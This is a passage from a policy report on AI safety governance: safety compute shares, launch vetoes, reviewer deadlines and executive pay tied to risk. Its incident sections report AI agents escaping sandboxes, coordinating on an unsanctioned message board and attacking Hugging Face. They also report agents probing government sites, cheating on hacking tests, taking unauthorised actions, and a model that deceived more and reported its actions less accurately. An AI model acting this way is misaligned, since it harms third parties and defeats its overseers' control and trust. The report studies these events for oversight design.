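| OpenAI's pledge, 20% | Alignment of superintelligence; later, all safety work | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years, with no schedule |
| Anthropic's estimate, about 6% | Work that Anthropic labelled as safety | Research and development compute | One week in July 2026 |
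| OpenAI's monitoring, about 20% | Monitoring of models in use | The inference compute it monitors | August 2026 |
| Bengio and colleagues' proposal, a third | Safety and ethical use | Research and development budgets | Permanent |

The one third that Bengio and colleagues want includes salaries, so Anthropic's 6% is not necessarily less than a fifth of it. If a statute required "one third" without specifying money or compute, companies could choose which to count.

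### Who should give up the chips

A company required to give more compute to safety has to take it from customers or from capability research, the work of making models more powerful. Gan's model compares the two options. It follows a single company from the point where AI can automate coding to the point where AI outperforms top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers.

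Capability research speeds up with the square root of its compute, so halving its share would move the end date from month 18 to about month 22. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of the company's initial rate of learning needs no dedicated compute, because staff also learn from studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns:

rate of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

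The rate is 1 at a 5% share and rises to about 1.21 at 10% and about 1.36 at 14.8%.

In Gan's model, danger comes partly from each month spent at a given level of capability and partly from each step up. He takes the starting point from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which going at full speed carries a 75% chance that people lose control of AI. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the beginning would reduce this chance to 40%. A regulator tries to minimise the danger without depriving customers of more than 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

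Taking a constant safety share of 14.8% out of customers' compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. Doing most of the safety work early lowers it to 51% for the same loss to customers. In the early version, safety starts with more than a third of the compute and returns to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. This works better because early safety knowledge reduces all later risk, and because customers lose less while the models are weaker and the company has fewer chips. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the early version lowers it to about 14%.

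Taking the chips from capability research also slows the arrival of each new capability, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up first. In Gan's main case, a unit of compute taken from research reduces danger by 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models, and also for the chips that research will release when it finishes. If those chips can serve customers immediately, the wait is a large loss, and taking compute from customers does less harm than taking it from research. Otherwise, taking it from research does less harm. The source that does less harm switches when customers would get 63.5% of compute after research finishes.

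When research starts with more than about 64% of the compute, taking chips from research sacrifices less than taking them from customers, however much customers can use afterwards. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from slowing capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below the threshold. The threshold itself can move anywhere from 43% to far above 100%, depending on how quickly extra service is assumed to lose its value to customers. Gan's advice to do the safety work early seems more robust. It could still be wrong if improving models made safety research more than about three times as productive over the 18 months, because it would then be better to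 wait for more capable AI researchers.

Gan says his numbers follow from one scenario's judgements and are not estimates. The benefit also depends on safety research working. If it produced no knowledge, moving chips to it from capability research would increase the danger, because the company would spend longer at each risky level. In a version where danger continues after the endpoint, a fixed safety share with the same loss to customers leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99%.

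The assumption in Gan's model that matters most for comparing levers is that everyone can see how the company uses its compute, the regulator can enforce the division, and the company has no aims of its own. OpenAI's pledge failed because this assumption did not hold. The model can help design an enforceable share, but it provides no evidence that a company would keep a voluntary one.

### Whether the company would have spent the money anyway

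A protected safety budget or compute share changes nothing if it only relabels existing spending or compute use. A company that would have given 5% of its compute to safety without any rule gives up nothing by promising 5%. If it promises 8%, it adds at most three percentage points, and less if managers count product testing as safety work.

Governments have long had this problem with earmarked money. When a central government gives a town a grant for schools, the town can cut its own spending on schools and use the savings for roads. Economists have often found that such a grant raises spending on its chosen purpose by less than the full amount, but by more than an equal rise in residents' income would. They call this the flypaper effect, because some of the money sticks where it lands. Grant-makers try to limit the substitution by requiring recipients to keep up their own spending. Federal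 money for schools in poor American districts, for example, must "supplement, not supplant" state and local funds.

This evidence probably makes reserved shares look better than they are. A grant brings in outside money and the grantor can check how it is spent, whereas a company's reserve adds no new resources and the same executives usually set both the reserve and the rest of the budget. They can therefore offset the reserve more easily than a town council can offset a grant.

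Substitution is likely to be greatest in comfortable times, when a company would pay for safety research anyway. A minimum matters most in a bad quarter, when a rival has just released a better model and managers are looking for chips. A share can therefore appear useless for years and still be worth having, if it survives the first emergency. OpenAI's share was never tested this way because the team never received the full amount.

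A company could follow the rule used for school grants and promise that reserved compute will add to a published baseline. The baseline would need at least several quarters of figures under fixed definitions, with safety research counted separately from monitoring. Anthropic's single week of data is too short for this, although the company plans to let outside evaluators follow such measurements from inside the company.

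### Safety research that also improves capability

A company might fill its safety reserve with work that makes its models more powerful. Even when everyone is honest, safety work can be hard to separate from capability work. In its 2023 Superalignment announcement, OpenAI gave reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce the kinds of answers people rate highly, as an example of a current alignment technique. The same technique helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use. The Superalignment team aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, which could probably do capability research as well.

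Gan tests how much this matters by making a regulator fix the shares before learning how safety research works. In the ten versions of his model where safety work does not advance capability, the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.28 percentage points higher than if the regulator had known everything in advance. Where safety work does advance capability, the gap can reach 5.9 points, even at the main budget with chips that can serve customers at once. The regulator could close that gap by learning whether this spillover exists, but learning whether safety research is unusually weak would not reduce it.

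The gap is less alarming than it sounds. It arises because safety work that speeds up capability burdens customers less, so the regulator could have required more of it and chose too small a share. But Gan's regulator counts earlier arrival as a benefit to customers. Someone who mainly wants dangerous capabilities to arrive later would count the same acceleration as a harm, and might prefer a smaller reserve limited to work with little commercial use.

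Spillover also affects which projects get compute. A manager who must spend 10% on safety and also wants a better product will prefer projects that serve both purposes. Some of these are valuable, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is often safer. The projects that lose out will be those whose success would be bad news for the company, such as an attempt to show that its newest model deceives its testers. A reserve protects these projects only if someone other than the product managers chooses what to run on it.

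## Veto rights over launches

If a safety team finds that a new model deceives its testers, that finding protects people only if someone can block the model's release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all describe a pre-release review, but they differ in who can block a release and whether that decision is binding.

### Advice, approval and the power to halt

A chief executive can release a model even if an adviser warns that it is too dangerous. Advice still has some force, because an executive who ignores a written warning will have to explain that decision if something goes wrong. A required approval is stronger because the launch can't go ahead until a named person or body agrees to it. Under a power to halt, the launch goes ahead unless that person or body stops it.

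A reviewer who firmly opposes a launch can stop it either by using a power to halt or by withholding a required approval. If the reviewer has not finished by the launch date, the launch goes ahead under a power to halt but waits under a required approval. For example, a hypothetical company plans 100 launches, 10 of them dangerous. Its reviewers always reach the right answer, but they finish on time for only 60% of launches, dangerous or not. With a power to halt, they stop six of the dangerous launches and the other four go out. If the company needs their approval, none of the ten goes out on schedule, but 36 harmless launches are also delayed.

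Delays like these create pressure to set a deadline. Under American merger law, two large companies can usually complete a merger once 30 days have passed without a challenge or further questions from the authorities. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration keeps a new drug off the market until it approves the drug, however long that takes. If a developer's policy treats a committee's silence as consent after five days, the committee has only the power to halt a launch, even if the policy calls it a power to approve.

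Both powers depend on what the reviewer gets to see. A reviewer who reads only the launch team's summary can judge only what the team chose to include. The trigger for review matters too, because a rule that applies once a danger is certain starts the review later than one that applies when the company cannot rule out the danger.

A launch veto also needs rules for overrides and restarts. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests recording who made any override, and why, before the release, so that a chief executive cannot go ahead first and explain later. He also suggests that the finance chief model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch, including continuing computing bills and missed promises to customers. If such a delay would cause a financial crisis, the holder of the veto will be very reluctant to use it. Restarts need a condition because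 without one, work resumes when executives lose patience, whether or not anyone has fixed the problem.

### Who decides at each developer

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises. Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has more power. Its powers are unusually well documented because California's attorney general had to decide whether to object to OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. OpenAI agreed to the conditions in the attorney general's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

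Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. This is valuable because it lets the committee act on dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the thresholds. On safety and security matters, paragraph 8 requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, so they cannot cite a duty to investors to resist the committee.

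Paragraph 9, which is harder to interpret, provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had described that practice in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Executives brief the committee on the evaluations for major releases, and the committee can delay a release until the executives have dealt with its concerns. That sounds more like a power to halt launches than a requirement that the committee approve them, so a launch probably goes ahead if the committee stays silent. The committee's remit includes model development, but paragraph 11 mentions halting only releases, which leaves some doubt about whether the committee can stop a training run.

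The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is not on the company's board, but paragraph 10 lets him attend all board meetings and see everything the directors receive about safety. He therefore depends less on the Safety Advisory Group than OpenAI's board did in 2024. However, the paragraph gives him no right to test results that executives keep from the directors.

OpenAI must notify the attorney general, but need not ask permission, before it makes any material change to the committee's authority. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. This makes the committee's power harder to remove than if it came from a policy that OpenAI could rewrite by itself. On paper, the committee's veto over launches is the strongest that any of the four companies has made public.

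Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when they justify going ahead by arguing that rivals' models already pose similar risks. A second opinion is sensible here, because competition makes the argument tempting and every developer can use it about the others. But someone must first decide that a case depends on this argument. GovAI described the February 2026 version of the policy as requiring approval when the decision rests "partly" on it, while Sharma, writing in October, describes cases that rely on it heavily. If the two executives wanted to avoid the board, they could present rivals' models as a minor part of their case.

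Outside such cases, Anthropic's board has no clear veto over a release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen anything in the company's prospectus that explicitly requires it to defer to the board on such a question. The board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee models. According to Anthropic, since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. This gives the trustees better evidence, but no power to stop a particular launch. Sharma asks how the company would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the Trust, and who ensures that it gets the required approvals before going ahead.

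The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* bars the general release of a model that reaches one of the listed capability levels until a governance body inside Google accepts the model's safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough. Google also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a leadership team can ask for more tests, demand further safeguards or approve the release. Meta does not release a model if its risk is "high" and stops developing it if the risk is "critical". Neither company describes a body outside management that could overrule these decisions.

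| Developer | Who decides on release | Who else can stop it | Rule for internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate, after advice | Safety and Security Committee | Safeguards during development for Critical models |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if the case rests on rivals' models | Published analysis within 30 days if risks are significantly greater |
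| Google DeepMind | Governance body inside Google | Nobody named | Review before large-scale use of some models |
| Meta | Leadership team | Nobody named | Development stops at "critical" risk |

### Three decisions to hold back at OpenAI

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI slowed one model, paused its most advanced training and withheld another model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the first of these as the company's first pause in development over safety.

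**The Astra slowdown.** OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased model called Astra did so well in tests that, on the night of August 6, the company concluded it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when told only the goal. The next day, OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold only on September 1, so waiting for certainty would have delayed the pause by more than three weeks.

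In July, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It restarted that run on August 28 and released Astra on September 3, which was 27 days after it announced the slowdown.

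Journalists differed slightly on what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. Fortune reported that it committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described a slowdown that the framework required until safeguards were in place. The framework's wording supports Axios, because it requires sufficient safeguards during development, which a company can provide by stopping work or by protecting the work as it continues. OpenAI did some of each, continuing some of Astra's training under the new rules while keeping a significant number of other tasks paused.

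The slowdown is still the best public example of a written threshold changing what a developer did, but the break-in makes it hard to tell how much of the change was due to the threshold. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face in particular, but by its own account it imposed the first restrictions immediately after that incident.

In its posts about the slowdown, OpenAI attributes the decision only to "we" and mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the Safety and Security Committee. It was probably an executive decision, since Altman defended it in public and the company's rules gave him or his delegate the authority to make it. It is not publicly known whether the committee used its formal powers.

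OpenAI also wrote the conditions for restarting and judged for itself that it had met them. *Path to Astra* (2026) presents substantial evidence for that judgment. In tests with tricks designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cybersecurity requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI designed this second test after the Hugging Face incident, so it mainly measured whether Astra would repeat a known failure.

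**The September training pause.** On September 20, an agent in a training exercise found a gap in a network filter and used it to reach a public chatbot outside its sandbox, the isolated environment it was meant to stay in. According to *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. They ended the exercise after two and a half hours.

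OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing an alarm applies only to the most serious alarms. If this alarm was among them, the reviewers were very late, but the limit may not have applied, because OpenAI considered the incident less severe than earlier ones. In either case, the staff on duty held the power to halt that mattered, because no committee of directors can meet within half an hour.

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. Hours later, it paused training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways*). The pause also covered evaluations and running the models with tools, so it went well beyond what a launch veto can do. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This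 condition doesn't specify which safeguards are needed, what evidence would be enough, or who must be confident. The company did not publicly say who ordered the pause or whether anyone used a formal veto.

Anthropic set a more definite condition when it paused some training of its own after Claude models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. This gave product managers a reason to want the security work finished properly, provided that someone else judged whether a team had passed. Anthropic had taken a different position in mid-August, when it said that its most capable models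 would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) calls this a delay, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not release the model at all and had dropped a launch planned for October.

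AP attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers raised, so their warning evidently reached someone with authority. Jain explained the decision publicly, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether she could block the launch herself, whether Altman decided or whether the committee intervened. The reasons were about the model's behaviour, not a new level of capability. Paragraph 11 was written for situations like this, where a model might pass the thresholds and still be unfit for release.

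OpenAI also gave up relatively little by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and already had a new flagship to sell. The announcement followed a report in the Wall Street Journal and came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when appearing careful had obvious advantages. Withholding a model while a rival was taking OpenAI's customers would be much stronger evidence.

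In all these cases the people in charge seem to have accepted the delay, and Altman was publicly calling for the whole industry to slow down. Nobody is known to have stopped a launch he wanted. The committee may still have mattered, since executives who expect an objection have a reason to act before it is raised. To learn whether it did, outsiders would need the committee's minutes, or at least a statement of what it was asked to approve and when.

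### What a launch veto misses

The best-known safety failures of summer 2026 happened before anyone had proposed a launch. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during OpenAI's July evaluation, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Transformer, OpenAI had deliberately turned off the models' safeguards against hacking for the evaluation. Constantin's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (2026) counts at least three escapes by OpenAI's evaluation agents within three weeks. The models in Anthropic's incidents were also being tested without their normal cybersecurity safeguards.

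OpenAI later concluded from further tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The same models were therefore more dangerous inside the company than they would have been when used by customers. Reviewers at a launch gate examine the customer version, with its safeguards switched on, so even a perfect reviewer there could not have prevented the attack.

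Holding the same review earlier would not be enough. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained to work on long tasks, which a limited number of employees had started to use. It failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. A review that relied on those evaluations would have approved the model. But a ban on internal use would have kept the company from discovering the failures before customers did. The practical compromise is to start with a few closely monitored users and require approval before each expansion of access.

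A successful launch veto can increase the danger inside a company. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

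How much blocking a launch reduces risk depends on the danger. If a model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, restricting it to vetted staff removes most of the risk. If it might break out of its sandbox or sabotage research, its own developer is one of the worst places to use it, because there it can reach the code and computers that produce the next model. A company that blocks the release of such a model but lets thousands of employees use it avoids the publicity while much of the risk remains. The company may also gain an advantage over its rivals, since the model can speed up its research while they work with weaker ones.

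A veto that covered these dangers would need to apply to the first internal use of a new model, to each large expansion of that use, and to tests with the safeguards off. Directors could not approve every test, because a developer may run thousands. They could approve rules for a class of tests and give staff on duty the power to halt any test, as OpenAI does with its alarms. Existing rules cover only some of these cases. For example, OpenAI's rule for Critical models did not apply when its agents attacked Hugging Face, because nobody had yet classified a model as Critical.

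### Reviewers with a deadline

Reviewers at a developer usually know when the company wants to launch. Some of the best evidence on how a target date affects reviewers comes from drug regulation. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide on most applications by a set date. The first targets were 12 months for ordinary drugs and six for priority ones. A drug is not automatically approved if the agency misses the date, but the agency has to defend its record when Congress renews the fees every five years.

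Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that the law concentrated approvals in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
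| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinues at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that the odds of later withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline as for other drugs. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, an invented baseline, about 10% of the drugs approved just before a deadline would be. The estimate is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare. With that baseline, the confidence interval would run from 2.6% to 36%.

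Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, which could explain their problems without any rush. The comparison partly answers this objection, because the other drugs included some that the FDA approved after their deadlines, and those were presumably difficult too. FDA officials disputed the study's data in a letter to the journal in July 2008. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reran their analysis and stood by their conclusion. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems after approvals just before a deadline. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees also suggested that deadlines may cut into discussion late in a review. These results support the original finding, though a replication by a different team would be more convincing.

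Deadlines can still do more good than harm. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs under the 1992 law saved 140,000 to 310,000 life-years, while drugs that were later withdrawn led to the loss of at most about 56,000. An AI developer could make a similar argument for launching a useful model sooner. The argument is weaker where a mistake could cause a catastrophe, because the FDA can withdraw a bad drug after it has harmed some patients, but a developer may not get a chance to correct its mistake.

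Unlike FDA reviewers, who don't work for the drug companies and can legally refuse approval, a developer's reviewers work for the company that wants to launch, and their colleagues may have planned around the launch date. Time pressure probably affects them at least as much, though nobody has measured this. The drug studies support moderate confidence that deadlines change the timing of approvals, and lower confidence about how much danger this lets through.

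A developer can reduce the pressure without giving up schedules. When a drug company submits major new data late in a review, the FDA can extend its target date by three months. A launch rule could similarly extend the review deadline whenever engineers change the model or a test produces an unexpected result. The company could also wait for its reviewers' approval before promising customers a date, so that asking for another month of tests would not mean breaking a promise.

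## Pay tied to risk outcomes

Reviewers are under less pressure to approve a launch if their managers have nothing to gain from it. At AI companies, managers usually own shares, which tend to become more valuable after a successful launch. Tying managers' pay to risk outcomes gives them something to lose if the launch goes badly.

### Five instruments

The mildest option is to base part of executives' annual bonus on a safety score. The board's pay committee sets targets at the start of the year and scores executives against them at the end, usually before anyone knows what the year's riskiest decisions will lead to.

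Under deferral, the company awards pay now but hands it over in stages, often in shares. This makes executives care about the company's value several years ahead, though it doesn't measure safety. It also lets the company cancel pay it hasn't yet handed over, which is called malus. Clawback recovers pay that executives have already received. Malus is much easier to enforce because the company already holds the money, whereas with clawback it may have to sue someone who has already spent the money or paid tax on it.

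Debt-like pay is a fixed sum, such as a pension or a bond, that the executive loses if the company fails. The sum doesn't grow if the company does very well, so the executive shares in the losses from a risky bet but not in the gains. In 2013, for example, the Swiss bank UBS began paying part of its senior staff's bonuses in notes that become worthless if the bank's capital falls below a set level.

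| Instrument | What counts | When | Who decides | What the employee can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | Targets for one year | Just after the year ends | Pay committee | Part of one bonus |
| Deferral | Share price, if the pay is in shares | Over several years | Nobody, once the schedule is set | Any fall in value, and often the whole sum on resigning |
| Malus | Listed events, such as misconduct | Before payment | Pay committee | Deferred pay |
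| Clawback | Listed events, such as misconduct | For some years after payment | Pay committee, then perhaps a court | Pay already received |
| Debt-like pay | Whether the company fails | Until the debt falls due | The contract | The whole fixed sum |

### What a delay costs an executive

Suppose an executive has $500 million in shares and a $5 million bonus, 20% of which depends on a safety score. If delaying a launch cuts the share price by 2%, the executive loses $10 million, while a safety score of zero would cost them $1 million. An executive who cared only about money would therefore launch on time even if this guaranteed a score of zero. Making the entire bonus depend on safety would not change the decision.

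The balance can be different for less senior staff. A manager with $2 million in shares and a $400,000 bonus, 20% of which again depends on safety, loses $40,000 from the delay but could lose $80,000 from a bad safety score. Safety scores therefore have the most influence on people who rarely make the final decision.

Malus and clawback can put much more at stake, but the executive will discount the threat if a failure is unlikely or the company might not collect. The threat outweighs the cost of delay when the stake is larger than:

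stake needed = cost of delay ÷ (reduction in the chance of failure × chance that the company collects)

If the company would collect half the time, the $10 million cost of delay gives these results:

| How much the delay reduces the chance of failure | Stake needed | Share of the executive's $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percentage points | $40 million | 8% |
| 10 points | $200 million | 40% |
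| 4 points | $500 million | 100% |
| 1 point | $2 billion | 400% |

A large recoverable stake can discourage an executive from taking a substantial risk, but no realistic stake is large enough to deter a risk of one in a hundred.

The executive's shares already provide some of this deterrence. If a failure cut the share price by 40%, the executive would lose $200 million. Reducing the chance of that by ten percentage points is worth $20 million, more than the delay costs. But this works only if investors would punish the failure while the executive still owns the shares. Malus and clawback add the most deterrence when the harm would fall on outsiders and the company would survive it.

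Deferring an executive's pay also reduces what the executive loses by delaying a product. A share price that falls because a product is a month late may recover when the product arrives, and a temporary fall matters little to someone who cannot sell for five years. If only half of the 2% fall lasts, the delay costs the executive $5 million, and every stake in the table halves. Debt-like pay also reduces the loss, by $2 million for each $100 million that the executive holds in fixed claims instead of shares.

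The calculation assumes the executive cares only about money. Someone with $500 million may care far more about their reputation, or about not causing a disaster, than about another $10 million. That would weaken the incentive from the shares and the threat of clawback equally.

### What AI developers disclose

The most detailed public figures come from Microsoft, which trains its own models and sells OpenAI's. Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) shows that security determined 10% of chief executive Satya Nadella's annual cash bonus. Security here means protecting the company and its customers from cyberattacks, and does not cover whether an AI model is safe to release.

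Nadella's target bonus as Microsoft's chief executive was 300% of his $2.5 million salary, or $7.5 million, and security accounted for 10% of it, or $750,000. His target stock award was $50 million, which depended on revenue growth in four areas and was then adjusted for shareholder returns relative to other large companies. Revenue from Xbox games and services had a 15% weight in the stock award, worth $7.5 million at target, or ten times the amount tied to security.

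The independent directors gave Nadella 140% for security, out of a possible 200%, which made that part of the bonus worth $1.05 million. Security was the lowest of his three operational scores, though still well above target. The directors mostly cited effort, such as devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to a security programme. They also considered Nadella's self-assessment. Effort is easier to observe than safety, but paying for it can reward a large programme that does not work.

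A year earlier, after Chinese hackers had broken into US officials' email through Microsoft's systems, Nadella asked the board to reduce his bonus. The board roughly halved it, to $5.2 million, but his total pay still rose 63% to $79.1 million because his stock awards were worth more. In October 2026, Microsoft disclosed that Nadella's latest pay package had fallen about 6%, to $90.6 million (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*). A 5% fall in Xbox content revenue helped lower his cash bonus.

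Microsoft can claw back executive pay after misconduct or a restatement of its accounts, but an executive who followed every rule and released a model that caused great harm would probably keep the money. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required a narrower clawback, which doesn't cover harm from models either. Listed companies must recover executive bonuses that were based on accounts later found to be wrong, even if nobody misbehaved.

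The front page of Anthropic's prospectus describes the company's safety purpose, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and five classes of stock, but does not mention any link between executive pay and safety. One of these classes, for employees other than the co-founders, carries votes on a few matters but no claim on profits. Most employees still have a lot of money at stake. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic was offering base salaries above $400,000 and was worried about what might happen if its staff became extraordinarily rich.

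There is no public sign that OpenAI ties anyone's pay to safety either. Its best-known pay clause discouraged people from speaking about safety. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman apologised, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and dropped the clause. The value of a power to cancel pay therefore depends on the permitted reasons for using it. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has long taken a salary of one dollar and no bonus, so tying either to a safety score would have no practical effect.

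Ordinary deferral can also work against safety. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the dangers of AI two months before any of his equity would have vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, which made his warning more credible. But few people will give up that much money, and a colleague with the same worries might stay quiet until their shares vest. A company that defers more pay to make executives careful should let employees who raise safety concerns keep their deferred pay.

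### Evidence from banks

Banks have tried these instruments on a large scale because many bankers earned big bonuses before 2008 on loans and trades that later failed. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) found that each firm's top five executives took out about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman Brothers in cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and the firms' collapse. They kept this money, much of which longer deferral would have put at risk.

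But large shareholdings did not make bank executives careful. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) compared banks' performance in the crisis with their chief executives' incentives beforehand. Banks whose chief executives' interests were closer to shareholders' did no better, and some evidence suggested they did worse. Most of these executives kept their shares going into the crisis and lost fortunes. They either did not see the danger or thought the gamble worthwhile. If they did not see it, a larger penalty would not have helped, because pay affects what people do about a known danger more than whether they notice it.

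Debt-like pay has a better record. Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2015) found that banks whose chief executives held more debt-like pay relative to shares before the financial crisis had a lower risk of default and performed better during the crisis. Cautious banks may have chosen to pay this way, so the pay may not have caused the difference.

Britain introduced some of the strictest rules. From 2016, the most senior bankers had to defer at least 40% of their bonuses, or 60% of the largest ones, for up to seven years, and banks had to be able to claw bonuses back for at least seven years. Regulators shortened the deferral period considerably in 2025, partly to help London compete. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021) studied Britain's earlier pay code, from 2010, and found that banks contributed less to risk in the financial system after it took effect, while their chief executives left more often. Regulators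 were also making banks hold more capital in those years, so the pay code may not explain all of the fall in risk.

In a laboratory experiment, the Bank of England economist Misa Tanaka and colleagues found that malus made participants choose safer investments than an ordinary bonus did. The effect weakened or disappeared when participants had to reach a high target to earn the bonus. The same could happen at an AI company that adds malus to pay but keeps growth targets that are hard to reach. In a model by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), moderate deferral of pay can make bank managers more careful, but very strict deferral requirements backfire. Managers value distant pay less, so motivating them to take care costs the bank more, and it settles for less care.

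Clawbacks can also shift bad behaviour to methods they don't cover. Chan and colleagues (2015) found that companies that adopted clawbacks for misstated accounts manipulated their accounting less, but then did more to raise reported profits in other ways, such as cutting research spending.

Boards sometimes use these powers. After a scandal over accounts opened by Wells Fargo employees without customers' permission, the bank took back or cancelled about $69 million of the pay of its chief executive, John Stumpf, and $67 million of the pay of Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank. Most of this was stock and options they had not yet cashed in. But the board acted in 2016 and 2017, years after the Los Angeles Times described the sales pressure behind the scandal in 2013. The practice had continued even though both executives had a great deal to lose throughout.

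The banking evidence supports moderate confidence that deferral and malus affect how much risk people take, but much less confidence that they prevent rare disasters.

### Transocean's safest year

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, nine of them employees of its owner, Transocean, and led to a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In April 2011, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our Company's history", based on its rate of recordable incidents and a rate of their potential severity (quoted in Transocean (2011), a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission). Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, objected that these statistics ignored the 11 deaths.

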